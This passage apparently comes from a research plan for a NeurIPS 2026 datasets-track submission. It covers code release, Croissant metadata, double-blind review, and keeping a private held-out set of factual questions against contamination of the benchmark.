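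NeurIPS requires authors to release working code when they submit if their main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a program that generates planted contradictions. For other studies, it encourages releasing code but accepts a justification for leaving it out. New datasets need a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing data. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) states that reviewers will see a flag on any submission whose file lacks the responsible-AI fields. These fields cover topics such as known biases, sensitive information and intended uses. Review is normally double-blind, so the registered plan needs a link that hides the authors' names.

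Bean and colleagues recommend holding some test items back because developers may train future models on published ones, but NeurIPS requires accepted papers to make their datasets public. The experimenters could publish every item behind the reported results, along with the programs that generated the contradictions and invented facts, so that anyone can produce new ones. The 4,500 factual questions are harder to replace, so it would be sensible to write several hundred more at the start, leave them out of the paper's results and keep them private for testing later models.
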